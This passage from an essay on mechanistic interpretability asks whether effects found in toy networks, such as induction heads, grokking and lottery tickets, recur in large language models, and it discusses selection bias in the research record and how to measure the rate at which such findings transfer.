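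A related head shows how regularly such parts can develop. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, as the first half of the induction circuit does. The study covered four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine versions trained from different random starts.

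In all of them, this kind of attention emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. In larger models it appeared somewhat earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The location of the heads was less consistent. In the smallest model, for example, they formed in the third layer in some versions and the fourth in others. It is therefore easier to predict when a known circuit will form in a new model than where it will form.

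Trott reports average correlations between the developmental curves of 0.99 within a size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise and level off will correlate strongly, so the narrow range of starting times is better evidence. Trott measured only where the heads attended, not whether they affected the models' predictions, and the largest model was small by current standards.

### What separates success from failure

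Six effects are too few for a statistical comparison, but they differ in ways that suggest what to look for.

| Effect | First data | First training conditions | What researchers found in large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking | artificial | many passes over little data | shorter or differently defined delays |
| Clock algorithm | artificial | many passes over little data | some of its parts, in a different procedure |
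| Gradient descent in context | artificial | a stream of new problems, all of one kind | no confirmed counterpart |
| Lottery tickets | real images | stable training of small classifiers | the effect after rewinding, in large image classifiers |
| Double descent | simple simulations and real images | little regularization, often noisy labels | a peak when part of the text repeats |
| Induction heads | ordinary text | ordinary language-model training | the same circuit, with a disputed role in in-context learning |

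An effect found with natural data can still fail to carry over. Lottery tickets first appeared in networks trained on real images, but the original procedure failed on harder image tasks. Training conditions explain more of the differences than the type of data does. Grokking and double descent both require a network to come close to fitting a limited set of examples, which a single pass over trillions of tokens prevents. Hernandez and colleagues brought back double descent by repeating training data, and Frankle and colleagues brought back trainable subnetworks by waiting until training was stable. These results are stronger evidence than the comparison in the table, because in each case the researchers changed the suspected condition and the effect returned.

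Gradient descent in context is an exception to this pattern. It has no confirmed counterpart in large models, even though the regression networks, like language models, trained on a constant supply of new examples. The obstacle seems to be the task. The toy networks only had to fit a linear rule to numbers, which would help a language model predict only a tiny share of its text.

Trott argues that a mechanism is more likely to recur across models if it works directly on tokens, helps predict the next token, and can have more abstract versions. Induction heads meet all three conditions. They can copy a repeated name, for example, which helps with almost any document. The modular-addition circuit also fits the idea. Large models share the parts of it that help with decimal numbers, but Llama does not add months modulo 12.

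Induction heads were also the only one of the six effects to combine natural text, ordinary training and a general operation, so the comparison cannot show which of the three mattered most. A useful test would be to search large models for a general operation first found in networks trained on artificial data, or for a highly specialized circuit first found in a small language model.

### Selection effects in the record

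Jeffares and van der Schaar chose the best-known cases, double descent, grokking and lottery tickets, partly for their popularity, and limited their discussion to effects that do not appear prominently in practical applications. This criterion excludes successes such as induction heads, so their examples can show that popular effects sometimes have little practical relevance, but not how often.

Supporters of toy models have the opposite problem, since they tend to cite a single success, the work on induction heads. When Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, asked how well insights from small models would hold in larger ones, Nanda said there was not much data and named induction heads as the main example. The survey by Barez and colleagues uses induction heads as its case study in three chapters.

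Unpublished searches are another source of bias. A failed search for a toy effect in a large model is hard to interpret and probably hard to publish. Dziri and colleagues reported their failed attempt to make GPT-3 grok as one experiment in a broader paper on reasoning. Fame can instead bias the record toward failures, because a failed search is more interesting when the original claim is well known. The idea that language models secretly perform gradient descent attracted several critical tests, while a less famous claim might have attracted none.

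Many effects found in toy models may never have been looked for in large ones. In the interview with The Inside View, Nanda complained about detailed research proposals on toy models that never include a check in real language models. Untested results are neither successes nor failures, and counting them as failures would give a much higher failure rate than leaving them out.

The count depends even more on how success is defined. If the same effect must appear in large language models under ordinary training, only induction heads clearly qualify among the six effects. If a related behaviour, a shared part or a repaired version is enough, five do. Counting the "gradient-descent-like" predictions that Dai, Gao and colleagues found for hidden Markov models would make it six. Specialists disagree in this way about the lottery ticket hypothesis. Jeffares and van der Schaar write that the evidence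 strongly indicates that it holds, citing later experiments and theory. Frankle and colleagues wrote that there was no empirical evidence for it in more challenging settings, and changed the procedure to get a positive result.

Even a random sample of six would give only a rough estimate of the true success rate. If one of the six succeeded, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from 0.4% to 64%.

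A better estimate would start with a complete list, such as every paper from one year's major conferences that reported a new effect in a toy model. For each effect, researchers would write down what would count as a counterpart in a large model before looking for one, then publish the result either way and report the cases they could not test. They would also need to choose the large models carefully because, as Trott notes, the models available for study are not a representative sample of possible ones, since developers built most of them for particular research or commercial purposes.
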